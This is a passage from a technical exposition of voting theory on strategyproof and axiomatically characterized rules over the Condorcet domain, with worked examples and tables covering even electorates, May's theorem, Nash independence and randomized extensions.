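If a rule gives a voter any weight, an alternative that this voter ranks first and all the others rank last wins with a probability equal to that weight. This kind of result is unavoidable on the domain of all profiles. Lederer cites a 2002 theorem by Benoît that no strategyproof SDS on that domain always elects an alternative that all but one of the voters rank first. On the Condorcet domain, the Condorcet rule always elects such an alternative, and it is the only rule in the table's family that does.

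Brandt and colleagues conclude that the Condorcet rule is the most appealing strategyproof rule on the domain, even among randomized rules. This doesn't follow from their theorem alone, since every value of w gives a strategyproof rule. Someone who wants minorities to win sometimes could choose w = 1/2, so that a group of 40 percent with a shared favourite gets it elected at least 20 percent of the time. Choosing w = 1 requires the further judgement that a majority who prefer the Condorcet winner to that favourite should always prevail.

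## Even numbers of voters and majority ties

The uniqueness theorems for odd n rely on pairs of profiles in which a single voter, by changing their ballot, replaces one Condorcet winner with another. No such pairs exist when n is even. Many more rules are then strategyproof on the Condorcet domain, including some that never elect the Condorcet winner.

### One voter cannot replace the winner

When n is even, a Condorcet winner leads every rival by at least 2, and one ballot can change a margin by at most 2. A single voter can therefore tie a rival with the winner but can't put the rival ahead.

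For example, suppose three voters report abc and one reports bac, so a beats b by 3 to 1. If one abc voter switches to bac, a and b tie at 2 to 2 and there is no Condorcet winner. A second voter has to switch before b wins. With five voters and a 3 to 2 lead for a, one switch is enough to make b win.

The domain divides into parts, one for each possible Condorcet winner. When n is even, no single misreport leads from one part to another. Strategyproofness only constrains pairs of profiles in the domain that differ in one ballot, and these pairs always lie within one part. A rule is therefore strategyproof on the domain exactly when it is strategyproof on each part, and its outcomes in one part don't restrict its outcomes in the others.

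Campbell and Kelly gave a two-voter example in 2003. With n = 2, a profile has a Condorcet winner only if both voters rank the same alternative first, so neither voter can change their first choice alone without leaving the domain. A rule that always elects voter 1's second choice is therefore strategyproof. If voter 1's ranking is abc, the rule elects b, and the only other ballot that keeps the profile in the domain is acb, with which c, voter 1's last choice, would win. The rule is also non-imposing, although it never elects the alternative that both voters like best.

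Electing voter 1's second choice is no longer strategyproof with four voters. If the other three rank a first, a is the Condorcet winner whatever voter 1 reports. If voter 1's true ranking is bac, voter 1 gets a by being honest and b by reporting abc. Electing voter 1's favourite among the alternatives other than the Condorcet winner is strategyproof for every even n, because voter 1 can't change which alternative is excluded and gets the best of the rest by being honest. With two voters, this rule is the same as electing voter 1's second choice.

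### Merrill's result

In 2003, Campbell and Kelly had neither found another strategyproof rule for even n of four or more nor proved that none existed, so they did not know whether their theorem held for those cases. In *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Rules over the Condorcet Domain* (2007), Lauren Merrill described the situation for even n as "quite different" and characterized the strategyproof rules there. The version Merrill published in 2011 shows that the uniqueness claim is false for even n and gives a counterpart to the theorem.

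Because the parts of the domain are separate, counterexamples are easy to build. The table shows three such rules for the case of three alternatives. All are deterministic, strategyproof and non-imposing for every even n ≥ 4, and none is a dictatorship or the Condorcet rule.

| Rule | Anonymous | Neutral | Elects a unanimous favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elect a if it is the Condorcet winner, and otherwise voter 1's favourite | No | No | Yes |
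| Elect voter 1's favourite among the alternatives other than the Condorcet winner | No | Yes | No |
| Elect b if a is the Condorcet winner, c if b is, and a if c is | Yes | No | No |

The third rule is absurd, but no single voter can manipulate it, since its outcome depends only on which alternative is the Condorcet winner. It also shows that non-imposition guarantees less when n is even. For odd n, a strategyproof and non-imposing rule must elect any alternative that everyone ranks first. The third rule elects b when everyone ranks a first, but it is still non-imposing because each alternative wins at some profile.

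The first rule is less strange, since a committee might keep the status quo a if it beats every other proposal, and otherwise let the chair choose. But two members can manipulate this rule together. Suppose the chair reports cab and the other three members report bac. Then b is the Condorcet winner, and the chair chooses c. If two of the others report abc instead, a beats each rival by 3 to 1 and wins, which both of them prefer to c.

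Two voters can move the profile from one part of the domain to another, which one voter can't do. Campbell and Kelly had already proved in 2003 that any non-dictatorial and non-imposing rule on the domain that neither individuals nor pairs can manipulate must be the Condorcet rule, even when n is even. This result requires a stronger assumption, since the members of a pair have to find each other and agree on what to report.

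Another way to avoid the problem is to assume so many voters that one more or less makes no difference. Merrill notes in an undergraduate thesis, *Strategy-Proofness on the Condorcet Domain*, that Dasgupta and Maskin do this by treating the electorate as a continuum. That approximates a large electorate but doesn't describe the exact set of strategyproof rules for a committee of four or six.

### A Condorcet rule with negative weight

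Brandt and colleagues prove that part of their mixture theorem holds for every n. On the profiles where a particular alternative is the Condorcet winner, any strategyproof and ex post efficient SDS is a weighted sum of the dictatorships and the Condorcet rule. For even n, unlike for odd n, the Condorcet rule's weight can be negative.

Their example for even n and three alternatives gives each dictatorship weight 1/(n − 1) and the Condorcet rule weight −1/(n − 1). With four voters, the four dictatorships have weight 1/3 each and the Condorcet rule has weight −1/3, so the weights sum to 4/3 − 1/3 = 1. If the ballots are cab, cba, acb and bca, then c is the Condorcet winner because it beats both a and b by 3 to 1.

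| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| From the four dictatorships | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| From the Condorcet rule | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Probability of winning | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In effect, the rule removes one of the Condorcet winner's first places and picks one of the remaining n − 1 first places at random. The probabilities are never negative, because with three alternatives a Condorcet winner always has at least one first place. If all four voters rank c first, c wins with probability 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, so the rule is non-imposing.

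It is also strategyproof. A single voter's lie can't change the Condorcet winner while keeping the profile in the domain, so the subtraction stays the same, and the lie can only move probability 1/3 from the voter's favourite to another alternative. For example, if the acb voter reports cab, the probabilities of a, b and c become 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which is worse for that voter.

No mixture of dictatorships and the Condorcet rule gives these lotteries. When three of the four voters rank a first and the fourth ranks b first, b wins with probability 1/3. In a mixture, this probability would be the weight on the fourth voter's dictatorship. The same is true of each voter, so the four dictatorships would have a total weight of 4/3, which is more than 1.

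The weights can be more extreme than in this example. When n is even, a majority contains at least n/2 + 1 voters, so any two majorities share at least two voters. With three alternatives, at least two voters therefore rank the Condorcet winner first, and a rule can cross out two of its first places. With four voters, this rule gives each dictatorship weight 1/2 and the Condorcet rule weight −1. On the ballots cab, cba, acb and bca, it elects a and b with probability 1/2 each and never elects c, the Condorcet winner. The rule is still strategyproof and non-imposing, and it always elects a unanimous favourite.

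With more alternatives, a negative weight can fail to give a lottery. Suppose six voters all rank a second, and b, c and d have two first places each. Then a beats each rival by 4 to 2 but has no first places, so a negative weight would make its probability negative.

### Anonymity and neutrality restore uniqueness

Campbell and Kelly returned to the even case in 2015 with stronger conditions, which Elkind and colleagues describe as replacing non-dictatorship with anonymity and non-imposition with neutrality. Campbell and Kelly proved that with at least four alternatives and at least three voters, the Condorcet rule is the only deterministic rule on the Condorcet domain that is strategyproof, anonymous and neutral. The result holds for odd and even n, as they note in their 2016 correction.

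Anonymity and neutrality both matter. In the table of counterexamples, the second rule is neutral but not anonymous, and the third is anonymous but not neutral. Wells (2024), in *Strategy-proof social choice functions on Condorcet domains*, also studies the form strategyproof rules take without anonymity.

To see how the two conditions work together, suppose everyone ranks a first but the rule elects something else. The ballot-by-ballot argument from the first step of Campbell and Kelly's 2003 proof then shows that a can't win at any profile in which everyone ranks it first. By neutrality, each of the other alternatives must win at some such profile.

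With four or more alternatives, at least three are left besides a, and voters can rank them in any order while keeping a on top. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, one voter is then a dictator over these remaining alternatives, which violates anonymity. So the rule has to elect a.

With three alternatives, only b and c are left, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two. A majority vote between b and c would be strategyproof. But when n is even, half of the voters can report abc and the other half acb. Swapping b and c on every ballot gives the same ballots, cast by different voters, so an anonymous and neutral rule can elect neither b nor c and must elect a.

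This argument covers only profiles with a unanimous favourite, but the theorem also has to cover all the others. Campbell and Kelly left open the case of three alternatives with n a multiple of four. Powers and Wells (2023) proved in *Another strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule* that the Condorcet rule is the only rule with the three properties in that case too.

Elkind and colleagues mention a different version of the result for even n, which Peters proved in 2019 assuming anonymity and Pareto optimality. For deterministic rules, Pareto optimality is the same as ex post efficiency. It also excludes the rule that elects b when everyone ranks a first.

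These theorems apply to deterministic rules and don't extend to rules that use chance. The two negative-weight rules and the uniform random dictatorship are all anonymous and neutral. But for someone who already wants a deterministic rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike, the choice is the same whether n is odd or even.

### Breaking ties with an extra ranking

Brandt and colleagues instead enlarge the domain by adding a ranking of the alternatives, fixed in advance, to the voters' ballots. The tie-breaking Condorcet domain contains every profile that has a Condorcet winner once this ballot is included, and the tie-breaking Condorcet rule elects that winner.

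When n is even, every nonzero majority margin is at least 2. The extra ballot changes each margin by 1, so it breaks ties but does not reverse any majority. Every profile with a Condorcet winner therefore keeps that winner, so the enlarged domain contains the whole Condorcet domain and the two rules agree there.

Brandt and colleagues call this a small extension, but it is large for small groups. If all rankings are equally likely, adding a fixed ballot to n random ones gives the same chance of a Condorcet winner as n + 1 random ballots, because no ranking is special. The figures for three alternatives are:

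| Voters | Condorcet domain | Tie-breaking Condorcet domain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 94.4% |
| 4 | 44.4% | 93.1% |
| 100 | about 80% | 91.3% |

The tie-breaking Condorcet rule is strategyproof on this domain. Any successful lie would also succeed under the ordinary Condorcet rule with n + 1 voters, one of whom submits the extra ranking, and no such lie exists.

The mixture theorem holds again on the tie-breaking Condorcet domain. For even n of at least four and at least three alternatives, the strategyproof and non-imposing SDSs on this domain are exactly the mixtures of the dictatorships and the tie-breaking Condorcet rule. The added profiles connect the parts of the domain, so one voter can again change the winner.

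They also rule out negative weights. Let the extra ranking be abc, and suppose the four voters report abc, bac, bac and cab. Alternatives a and b tie, and a beats c by 3 to 1, so a is the winner after the tie-break. If the cab voter reports cba instead, b beats both rivals by 3 to 1. Here is what happens if we extend the rule with weights 1/3 and −1/3 to these profiles:

| Fourth voter's ballot | a | b | c |
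|---|---|---|---|
| cab (honest) | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| cba (false) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The voter prefers a to b, so lying benefits them whatever their utilities are. The Condorcet domain excludes the first profile because it has a majority tie, so the problem can't be detected there.

### The cost in neutrality

The extra ranking favours some alternatives over others. If two voters report abc and two report bac, the tie-breaking order abc makes a the winner. If a and b are swapped on every ballot, two voters still report each ranking, so the tie-breaking Condorcet rule still elects a, whereas a neutral rule would now have to elect b. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) notes more generally that fixed tie-breaking orders can make a neutral rule non-neutral.

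The domain isn't neutral either. Suppose the ballots are acb, acb, bac and cba. Alternative a ties with b and beats c by 3 to 1, so the tie-breaking order abc makes a the winner. If we swap a and b, the ballots become bca, bca, abc and cab. Now a beats b on the tie-break, b beats c by 3 to 1, and c beats a by 3 to 1. The renamed profile has a cycle and lies outside the domain.

One could define neutrality to ignore such cases, as Barberà, Berga and colleagues (2024) do in *Condorcet consistency and pairwise justifiability under variable agendas*. They compare a profile with its renamed version only if both belong to the domain. The tie-breaking rule fails even this weaker test, because the profile with two abc and two bac ballots stays in the domain when a and b trade names.

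The rule treats alternatives differently only when there is a tie, which is rare in a large electorate and common in a committee of four. A committee may want this bias, for instance if it puts the status quo first in the order so that the status quo wins every tie. An order that fixes in advance which candidate wins a tie is much harder to justify in an election for office.

A committee can avoid favouring any alternative by counting the chair's ballot twice, though the rule then no longer treats all voters alike. When n is even, this too only breaks ties. The rule is strategyproof wherever the doubled count produces a Condorcet winner, because a lie by the chair has the same effect as a joint lie by two voters under the ordinary Condorcet rule, which groups can't manipulate.

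Brandt and colleagues show that the random dictatorships are the only strategyproof and non-imposing SDSs on the domain of all profiles with a weak Condorcet winner. These are the profiles that some tie-breaking order would resolve. Admitting all of them might seem fairer because it treats the alternatives alike.

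## Other conditions that single out the Condorcet rule

Strategyproofness matters most when voters know enough about the other ballots to lie effectively. Several theorems give reasons to prefer the Condorcet rule even if voters are honest. They show that, on the Condorcet domain, it is the only rule that meets certain conditions on how the outcome should change when voters change their minds or an alternative is removed.

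### May's theorem

These results build on a theorem about two alternatives that Kenneth May published in 1952. A rule may choose one winner or declare a tie. Majority rule, with a tie when the vote is equal, is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Positive responsiveness means that if x wins or ties and a voter switches from y to x, then x becomes the only winner.

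Consider the main step of the proof with 19 voters. Suppose b is among the winners when a leads by 10 to 9. By anonymity and neutrality, a is then among the winners when b leads by 10 to 9. If one of b's supporters switches to a, then a leads by 10 to 9 and must be the only winner, which contradicts the assumption. So a wins alone at 10 to 9, and still wins alone if more voters switch to a.

When n is even, the proof needs profiles with an equal vote, which lie outside the Condorcet domain. With ten voters, a rule could declare a tie at 6 to 4 and elect the leader only at 7 to 3 or more. No single switch within the domain reveals a violation, because one switch away from the leader at 6 to 4 gives 5 to 5, which is outside the domain. *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule* (Horan, Osborne and Sanver, 2019) therefore uses full positive responsiveness, which also covers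 several voters switching at once. If two voters switch and turn a 4 to 6 deficit into a 6 to 4 lead, the alternative they switch to must win alone.

May's theorem can't distinguish between the rules in this report, because with two alternatives Plurality, Borda and the Condorcet rule all equal majority rule. With three or more, many rules satisfy May's conditions, and the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote that a complete description of them "does not appear to be easy to achieve".

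### Nash independence

Horan and colleagues add one condition, Nash independence, to May's three. It requires that the winners stay the same when losing alternatives are removed. The mathematician John Nash used a condition of this kind in his 1950 theory of bargaining.

In the 19-voter profile, Plurality and Borda both violate it.

| Alternatives available | Plurality | Borda | Condorcet rule |
|---|---|---|---|
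| a, b, c | a | b | c |
| b, c (a withdraws) | c | c | c |
| a, c (b withdraws) | c | c | c |

Borda elects b from all three alternatives, but if a withdraws, c beats b by 10 to 9. Plurality elects a, but if b withdraws, c beats a by 10 to 9. In each case the withdrawal of a loser changes the winner. This cannot happen under the Condorcet rule, because a Condorcet winner still beats every alternative that remains.

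Every scoring rule can change its winner when a losing candidate withdraws. On the 11-voter profile from the section on Condorcet efficiency, every scoring rule elects b when a, b and c are available, but elects a if c withdraws, because a beats b by 6 to 5.

### The theorem for three or more alternatives

With more than two alternatives, Horan and colleagues state full positive responsiveness as follows. Suppose x is among the winners, and one or more voters move x up past y without changing the order of the other alternatives. Then x must still win, y must lose, and no alternative that lost before may win.

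On profiles with a Condorcet winner, the Condorcet rule is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, full positive responsiveness and Nash independence. This theorem holds for any number of voters. When the number is odd, it is enough to consider changes by one voter at a time.

If a rule always elects a single alternative, the proof takes one step. Let c be the Condorcet winner and suppose the rule elects x instead. If all alternatives except x and c are removed, x still wins by Nash independence, which contradicts May's theorem because a majority prefers c to x.

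The same step also shows that x can't tie with c alone, so a rule that doesn't elect c alone must elect at least two other alternatives. Suppose a rule declares a tie between a and b in the 19-voter profile. If one of the abc voters reports bac instead, b moves past a and every comparison with c stays the same, so c is still the Condorcet winner. By positive responsiveness, b is now the only winner. If a withdraws, b should still win, but c beats b by 10 to 9.

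This manoeuvre works whenever some voter ranks all the wrongly elected alternatives on the same side of c. The voter raises the lowest of them above the others without crossing c, and only that one can still be elected. The manoeuvre can therefore fail only if every voter ranks at least one of them above c and at least one below. If there are exactly two, x and y, each voter then prefers exactly one of them to c. At least half the voters must prefer the same one to c, which is impossible because c beats both.

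That completes the proof for three alternatives. With more, there could be three or more wrong winners, but one voter can reduce them to two:

1. Of the wrong winners above c on this voter's ballot, move the lowest to the top. The others above c drop out.
2. Of those still winning below c, move the lowest up to just below c. The others below c drop out.

At most two wrong winners remain, and the previous argument rules that out.

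Dropping any one of the four conditions lets in other rules.

| Rule | Condition it violates |
|---|---|
| Elect voter 1's favourite | Anonymity |
| Elect whichever available alternative comes first in the alphabet | Neutrality |
| Declare a tie among all available alternatives | Positive responsiveness |
| Borda, with ties left as ties | Nash independence |

As Borda's place in the table shows, the theorem will not persuade defenders of the Borda rule. They reject the premise that a choice between two alternatives should not depend on what else is on the ballot, and Nash independence is close to that premise. For someone who accepts the premise, the theorem turns an informal argument for majority rule into a proof.

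Plurality also violates positive responsiveness. Suppose one cba voter in the 19-voter profile reports bca, so a and b tie with 7 first places each. If another cba voter then reports cab, a moves above b in that voter's ranking, but the tie remains because Plurality counts only first places. Robert Goodin and Christian List proved in 2006 that if a rule may use only each voter's favourite, natural versions of May's conditions lead to Plurality. Horan and colleagues reply that favourites alone may not be enough to identify the Condorcet winner.

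### Slightly larger domains

Horan and colleagues prove that no rule satisfies all four conditions on a domain that includes every profile with a Condorcet winner and every profile in which a single voter could create one by moving an alternative up. The result holds when there are at least three voters and three alternatives, and at least four of one or the other.

The four-voter profile from the first section is enough to show the conflict. Two voters rank abc, one ranks bca and one ranks cab. Alternative a beats b by 3 to 1 and ties with c, while b beats c by 3 to 1. A rule with all four properties has no possible outcome here:

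- **c cannot be among the winners.** If it were, let one abc voter report cab. Since c has moved past a and b, it must now win alone, and it must still do so if a withdraws. But b and c now tie by 2 to 2, so by May's theorem both should win.
- **a cannot win alone.** If b withdraws, a and c tie by 2 to 2, so both should win.
- **b cannot win, alone or with a.** If c withdraws, a beats b by 3 to 1, so a should win alone.

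If voters may rank alternatives as equal, the conflict already arises with three voters and three alternatives. With strict rankings, it does not arise in that case, because a rule can elect the Condorcet winner when there is one and declare a three-way tie when there is a cycle. With three voters, improving any alternative in a cycle breaks the cycle and makes that alternative the Condorcet winner.

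The result depends on the exact form of independence. A related condition, which the statistician Herman Chernoff proposed in 1954, requires only that each winner remain a winner after others withdraw, so new winners can join. The theorem for the Condorcet domain still holds if this condition replaces Nash independence, but one can now also include all profiles with a weak Condorcet winner and elect every weak winner. In the four-voter profile, that rule elects a, and if b withdraws, a and c tie. Chernoff's condition allows c to join a, while Nash independence does not. Chernoff's condition also leads to an impossibility once a domain includes a profile without even a weak winner.

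### Dasgupta and Maskin's theorems

A different way to argue for majority rule is to ask how often each rule behaves well. Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, restrict each voter's ranking to the same fixed set. They say that a rule works well on a set of rankings if it satisfies five conditions there:

- it never elects a Pareto-dominated alternative;
- it is anonymous;
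- it is neutral;
- a winner still wins if others withdraw;
- it elects a single winner, apart from exceptional cases such as exact ties.

No rule works well on the set of all rankings. Majority rule works well on cycle-free sets and no others. Plurality works well only if every three alternatives include one that no voter ranks first among them. Borda requires much more agreement, because every three alternatives must include one that all voters put in the same position among them, which leaves at most two of the six possible rankings of the three. The table compares the rules on the three kinds of largest cycle-free set for three alternatives.

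| Restriction | Majority rule | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ranks b last | Works well | Fails | Fails |
| Nobody ranks b first | Works well | Works well | Fails |
| Nobody ranks a second | Works well | Fails | Fails |

Whenever some voting rule works well on a set of rankings, majority rule does too. If a rule disagrees with majority rule somewhere on a cycle-free set, exceptional cases aside, then majority rule works well on some set where the other rule does not.

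Earlier theorems of this kind assumed an odd number of voters to avoid ties. Dasgupta and Maskin object that this assumption "presumably holds only half the time". They assume a continuum of voters instead, which makes exact ties negligible.

The five conditions don't single out majority rule on every set of rankings. If the only allowed rankings are abc and cba, a rule that elects the smaller group's favourite unless everyone agrees also satisfies all five. In 2020, Dasgupta and Maskin added strategyproofness, including against coalitions, and proved that majority rule is then the only rule that meets all the conditions on any set of rankings where some rule does.

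For example, the smaller-group rule elects c when 60 percent of voters rank abc and 40 percent rank cba. If a third of the abc voters report cba instead, the groups become 40 and 60 percent, and the rule elects a, their favorite. In general, any anonymous and neutral rule that lets a minority prevail between two alternatives gives some members of the majority a reason to pose as members of the minority. The independence condition extends this argument to ballots with more than two alternatives. The Condorcet rule is also the only rule that meets the conditions if coalitions are limited to arbitrarily small shares of the electorate, or if they may report rankings from outside the set.

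These theorems cover cycle-free sets, so they don't directly apply to a domain like the Condorcet domain, where every ranking can occur. They allow for lies that create a cycle, in which case Dasgupta and Maskin's rule draws the winner from the Smith set. The proof that no cautious coalition gains is similar to the one for the Condorcet rule. Suppose x wins when everyone is honest. If x is no longer the Condorcet winner after the lie, some alternative y in the draw gets at least half the reported votes against x. Every member of the coalition must prefer y to x, since none of them will risk a worse outcome than x, so the lie added no votes for y over x. At least half of the honest ballots would then rank y above x, which contradicts the fact that x beat y when everyone was honest.

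### Justifying a change of winner

Barberà and colleagues derive the Condorcet rule from a single condition, pairwise justifiability, which applies to rules that always elect one alternative. If x wins in one situation and y wins in another, and both are available in both situations, the condition requires that at least one voter ranks some alternative below x in the first situation and above x in the second.

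The condition covers withdrawals, since a withdrawal changes nobody's ranking. Borda's switch from b to c when a withdraws is therefore unjustified. The condition also covers changes of opinion. If two acb voters in the 19-voter profile report cab instead, c gains two points and overtakes b under Borda by 22 to 21, although both voters rank b last before and after the change. Plurality has the same fault. If two cba voters report bca instead, b replaces a as the winner, although both voters still rank a last.

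The Condorcet rule satisfies the condition on the domain. If x was the Condorcet winner before and y is now, a majority used to prefer x to y and a majority now prefers y to x, so at least one voter has moved y from below x to above it.

Barberà and colleagues also prove the converse, that an anonymous, neutral and pairwise justifiable rule on the Condorcet domain must elect the Condorcet winner. To illustrate the proof with the 19-voter profile, suppose such a rule elected a, although c beats a by 10 to 9.

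1. On every ballot, move a and c to the top two places, keeping their order. Nothing has moved past a, so a still wins. There are now ten cab voters and nine acb voters.
2. Rename a as c and c as a. By neutrality, c wins when there are ten acb voters and nine cab voters. By anonymity, it doesn't matter who they are.
3. Let one acb voter switch to cab. Nothing has moved past c, so c still wins. But this is again a profile with ten cab voters and nine acb voters, where a was supposed to win.

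The theorem holds for any number of voters and alternatives, and voters may rank alternatives as equal. It also holds on several smaller domains, including single-peaked profiles for a fixed order. It holds when n is even because its condition applies to any two profiles, however many ballots differ. Strategyproofness for individuals applies only to profiles that differ in one ballot, which is why so many rules satisfy it when n is even.

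Papers differ in what they count as the domain when alternatives can withdraw. In the profile (dabc, dbca, dcab), d is the Condorcet winner, but a, b and c form a cycle if d withdraws. Horan and colleagues keep the profile for choices from all four alternatives and leave out the choice from a, b and c. Barberà and colleagues exclude the whole profile if voters may face the choice from a, b and c.

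With strict rankings and a fixed list of alternatives, pairwise justifiability is the same as Maskin monotonicity, which requires a winner x to keep winning if no voter moves another alternative from below x to above it. In *An axiomatic derivation of Condorcet-consistent social decision rules*, Yonta Mekuko, Moyouwou and colleagues (2021) consider rules that elect every weak Condorcet winner when one exists. These rules satisfy Maskin monotonicity on profiles with a weak Condorcet winner, but on the set of all profiles none of them satisfies it if there are at least three alternatives and either three voters or more than four.

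The cycle abc, bca, cab shows this for three voters. If a is among the winners, suppose the bca voter reports cba instead. No alternative has moved past a, but c is now the Condorcet winner, so a loses. The same argument works for b and c.

Yonta Mekuko and colleagues also replace withdrawals with changes to the ballots. They raise two alternatives to the top of every ballot, keeping their relative order, and see which one wins. Their top consistency condition requires that if some alternatives win every such contest they enter, exactly those alternatives win the original election. In the 19-voter profile, c beats both a and b by 10 to 9 under both Plurality and Borda, yet neither rule elects c on the original ballots. Top consistency and mild versions of May's conditions for these two-way contests together characterize the rules that elect exactly the weak Condorcet winners whenever any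 exist. On the Condorcet domain, all these rules coincide with the Condorcet rule.

### Joining electorates

The Condorcet rule has two further properties on the Condorcet domain, but they don't single it out, because scoring rules have them on all profiles. They matter because critics often say that Condorcet extensions lack them, which is false on this domain.

Reinforcement requires that if two separate groups of voters have winners in common, exactly those common winners win when the groups vote together. The Condorcet rule satisfies this on the domain because the two groups' pairwise margins add, so a Condorcet winner of both groups is also the Condorcet winner of the combined electorate.

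In 1978, Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved that no Condorcet extension satisfies reinforcement on all profiles with three or more alternatives. The nine-voter example from the dispute with Borda gives a short proof. The six newcomers, two each with the rankings acb, bac and cba, produce a cycle. Suppose a Condorcet extension elects a from their ballots, alone or in a tie. The other three voters have the rankings abc, abc and bac, so a is their Condorcet winner. By reinforcement, a should win alone when all nine vote, but the Condorcet winner of the combined profile is b.

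Electing another alternative from the cycle doesn't avoid the contradiction. If b is among the newcomers' winners, add three voters with bca, bca and cba instead. These three elect b, but c is the Condorcet winner of all nine voters. If c is among the newcomers' winners, adding three voters with cab, cab and acb leads to the same contradiction.

### Abstaining

Participation requires that no voter gain by abstaining. On the Condorcet domain, a single abstention can't change the winner. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner when everyone votes and a different candidate y is the Condorcet winner when one voter abstains. The margin g(x,y) would have to fall from at least 1 to at most −1, but removing one ballot changes a margin by only 1.

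A group of voters can change the winner by abstaining, but not to one that every member prefers. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner when they vote, and they all prefer y to x. If they abstain, y loses votes against x and x loses none, so x still beats y, and y can't be the Condorcet winner.

Both profiles must lie in the domain. In the 19-voter profile, if one of the bca voters abstains, c still beats b, but a and c tie 9 to 9, so there is no Condorcet winner. Black's rule then uses Borda scores, which are 16 for a and 19 each for b and c. With a fair tie-break, the abstaining voter gets an even chance of b or c instead of c for certain, and prefers this because they rank b above c.

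With three alternatives, some Condorcet extensions avoid the no-show paradox, in which a voter gets a better result by not voting. One is maximin with a fixed order for breaking ties. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that no Condorcet extension avoids the paradox with four or more alternatives and at least 25 voters. Felix Brandt, Christian Geist and Dominik Peters later lowered the number of voters to 12 and showed that some Condorcet extension does avoid it with four alternatives and 11 voters.

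## What happens when profiles without a Condorcet winner are admitted

For an odd number of voters, the strategyproof and non-imposing rules on the Condorcet domain are the mixtures of dictatorships and the Condorcet rule. Adding a single profile to the domain can remove the Condorcet rule from these mixtures. A rule meant to elect Condorcet winners must then either give them only part of the probability or let some voters gain by lying.

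### One extra profile

Brandt and colleagues prove that when n is odd, random dictatorships are the only strategyproof and non-imposing rules on any connected domain that strictly contains the Condorcet domain.

With three voters and three alternatives, the Condorcet domain has 204 profiles. Suppose we add only the cycle abc, bca, cab. On the original 204 profiles, a strategyproof and non-imposing SDS must still be a mixture, with weight w on the Condorcet rule and weights v₁, v₂ and v₃ on the three voters. We can find each alternative's probability at the cycle by making one swap that leaves that alternative in place and leads back into the Condorcet domain.

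| Alternative | Swap | New ballots | Condorcet winner | Probability of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Voter 2 swaps b and c | abc, cba, cab | c | v₁ |
| b | Voter 3 swaps a and c | abc, bca, acb | a | v₂ |
| c | Voter 1 swaps a and b | bac, bca, cab | b | v₃ |

Under a strategyproof rule, when a voter swaps two adjacent alternatives, the probability of the third doesn't change. So a, b and c also have probabilities v₁, v₂ and v₃ at the cycle. These add up to 1 − w, but a lottery's probabilities must add up to 1, so w = 0.

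The general proof is similar. When n is odd and a profile has no Condorcet winner, every alternative x loses to some y. If the voters who prefer y to x all move y to the top, y becomes the Condorcet winner and x stays where it was. Because the domain is connected, x has the same probability in both profiles, namely the total weight of the voters who rank it first. Summing these probabilities over all alternatives again gives 1 − w, which must equal 1, so w is 0.

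One extra profile is enough for every odd n. In a larger electorate, we can add pairs of voters with the opposite ballots abc and cba to the three-voter cycle. The two ballots in each pair cancel out, so the margins are still 1. With 19 voters, we add eight pairs. If there are more than three alternatives, every voter ranks the others below a, b and c.

The set of all profiles is connected, so for odd n the theorem implies both Gibbard's random dictatorship theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. When n is even and at least four, Brandt and colleagues prove the same result for connected domains that strictly contain a tie-breaking Condorcet domain.

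The Condorcet domain is therefore maximal, but in large electorates it is not the largest domain with an attractive strategyproof rule. The domain on which Campbell and Kelly characterized Plurality contains more profiles. The theorem covers only domains that include every profile with a Condorcet winner, and this one leaves out some, such as those in which two alternatives tie for the most first places.

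### Profiles that no single voter can reach

Adding a profile without a Condorcet winner to the domain preserves strategyproofness if no single voter can move between that profile and the rest of the domain by changing their ballot. Suppose three voters rank abc, three rank bca and three rank cab. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 6 to 3. One ballot can change each margin of 3 by at most 2, so every alternative still loses to another after any one voter changes their ballot. If we add only this profile to the Condorcet domain for nine voters, a rule that elects the Condorcet winner on every other profile is therefore strategyproof, whatever it elects on this one.

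This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the enlarged domain isn't connected. With three alternatives, nine is the smallest odd number of voters for which such a profile exists. Each of the three margins in the cycle must be at least 3, so their sum is at least 9. Each ballot adds at most 1 to that sum, because it can agree with at most two of the three results.

Two voters acting together can still manipulate the rule in the nine-voter example. If the rule elects a with positive probability at the added profile, two of the bca voters can report cba. This makes c the Condorcet winner, because c beats a by 6 to 3 and b by 5 to 4. The two voters then get their second choice for certain instead of a lottery that might elect their last choice. If b has positive probability, two of the cab voters can report acb and get a. If c has positive probability, two of the abc voters can report bac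 and get b. At least one alternative must have positive probability, so some pair can always gain.

Brandt and colleagues prove a general version for groups that doesn't require connectedness. If a domain contains the Condorcet domain and at least one profile in which every alternative loses to some other one, only dictatorships are group-strategyproof and non-imposing on it. For odd n, this covers every domain that strictly contains the Condorcet domain. For even n, a larger domain can also include profiles that lack a Condorcet winner only because of ties, which is why the tie-breaking Condorcet rule is group-strategyproof on its own domain.

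### Drawing at random when there is no winner

The most natural way to extend the Condorcet rule to all profiles is to elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise choose an alternative uniformly at random. Richard Potthoff proposed this rule for three alternatives in 1970. It treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike, but a voter can manipulate it in two ways.

First, a voter can replace a random draw with a certain winner by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the ballots are abc, bca and cab. If everyone is honest, each alternative wins with probability 1/3. If voter 1 reports bac instead of abc, b beats a and c by 2 to 1 each and wins for certain.

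A voter can also misreport to replace a certain winner with a random draw. Suppose the ballots are abc, bac and cba. Then b is the Condorcet winner. If voter 1 reports acb instead of abc, c beats b, b still beats a, and a still beats c, all by 2 to 1. The ballots now form a cycle, so the rule draws one of the three alternatives at random.

In both cases, voter 1 has the ranking abc and chooses between b for certain and a uniform draw. Let the voter's utility be 1 for a, t for b and 0 for c. The draw has expected utility (1 + t)/3, so the voter prefers b if t is above 1/2 and the draw if t is below 1/2.

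| Utility of b | Value of the draw | Lie that pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | Report bac in the first profile |
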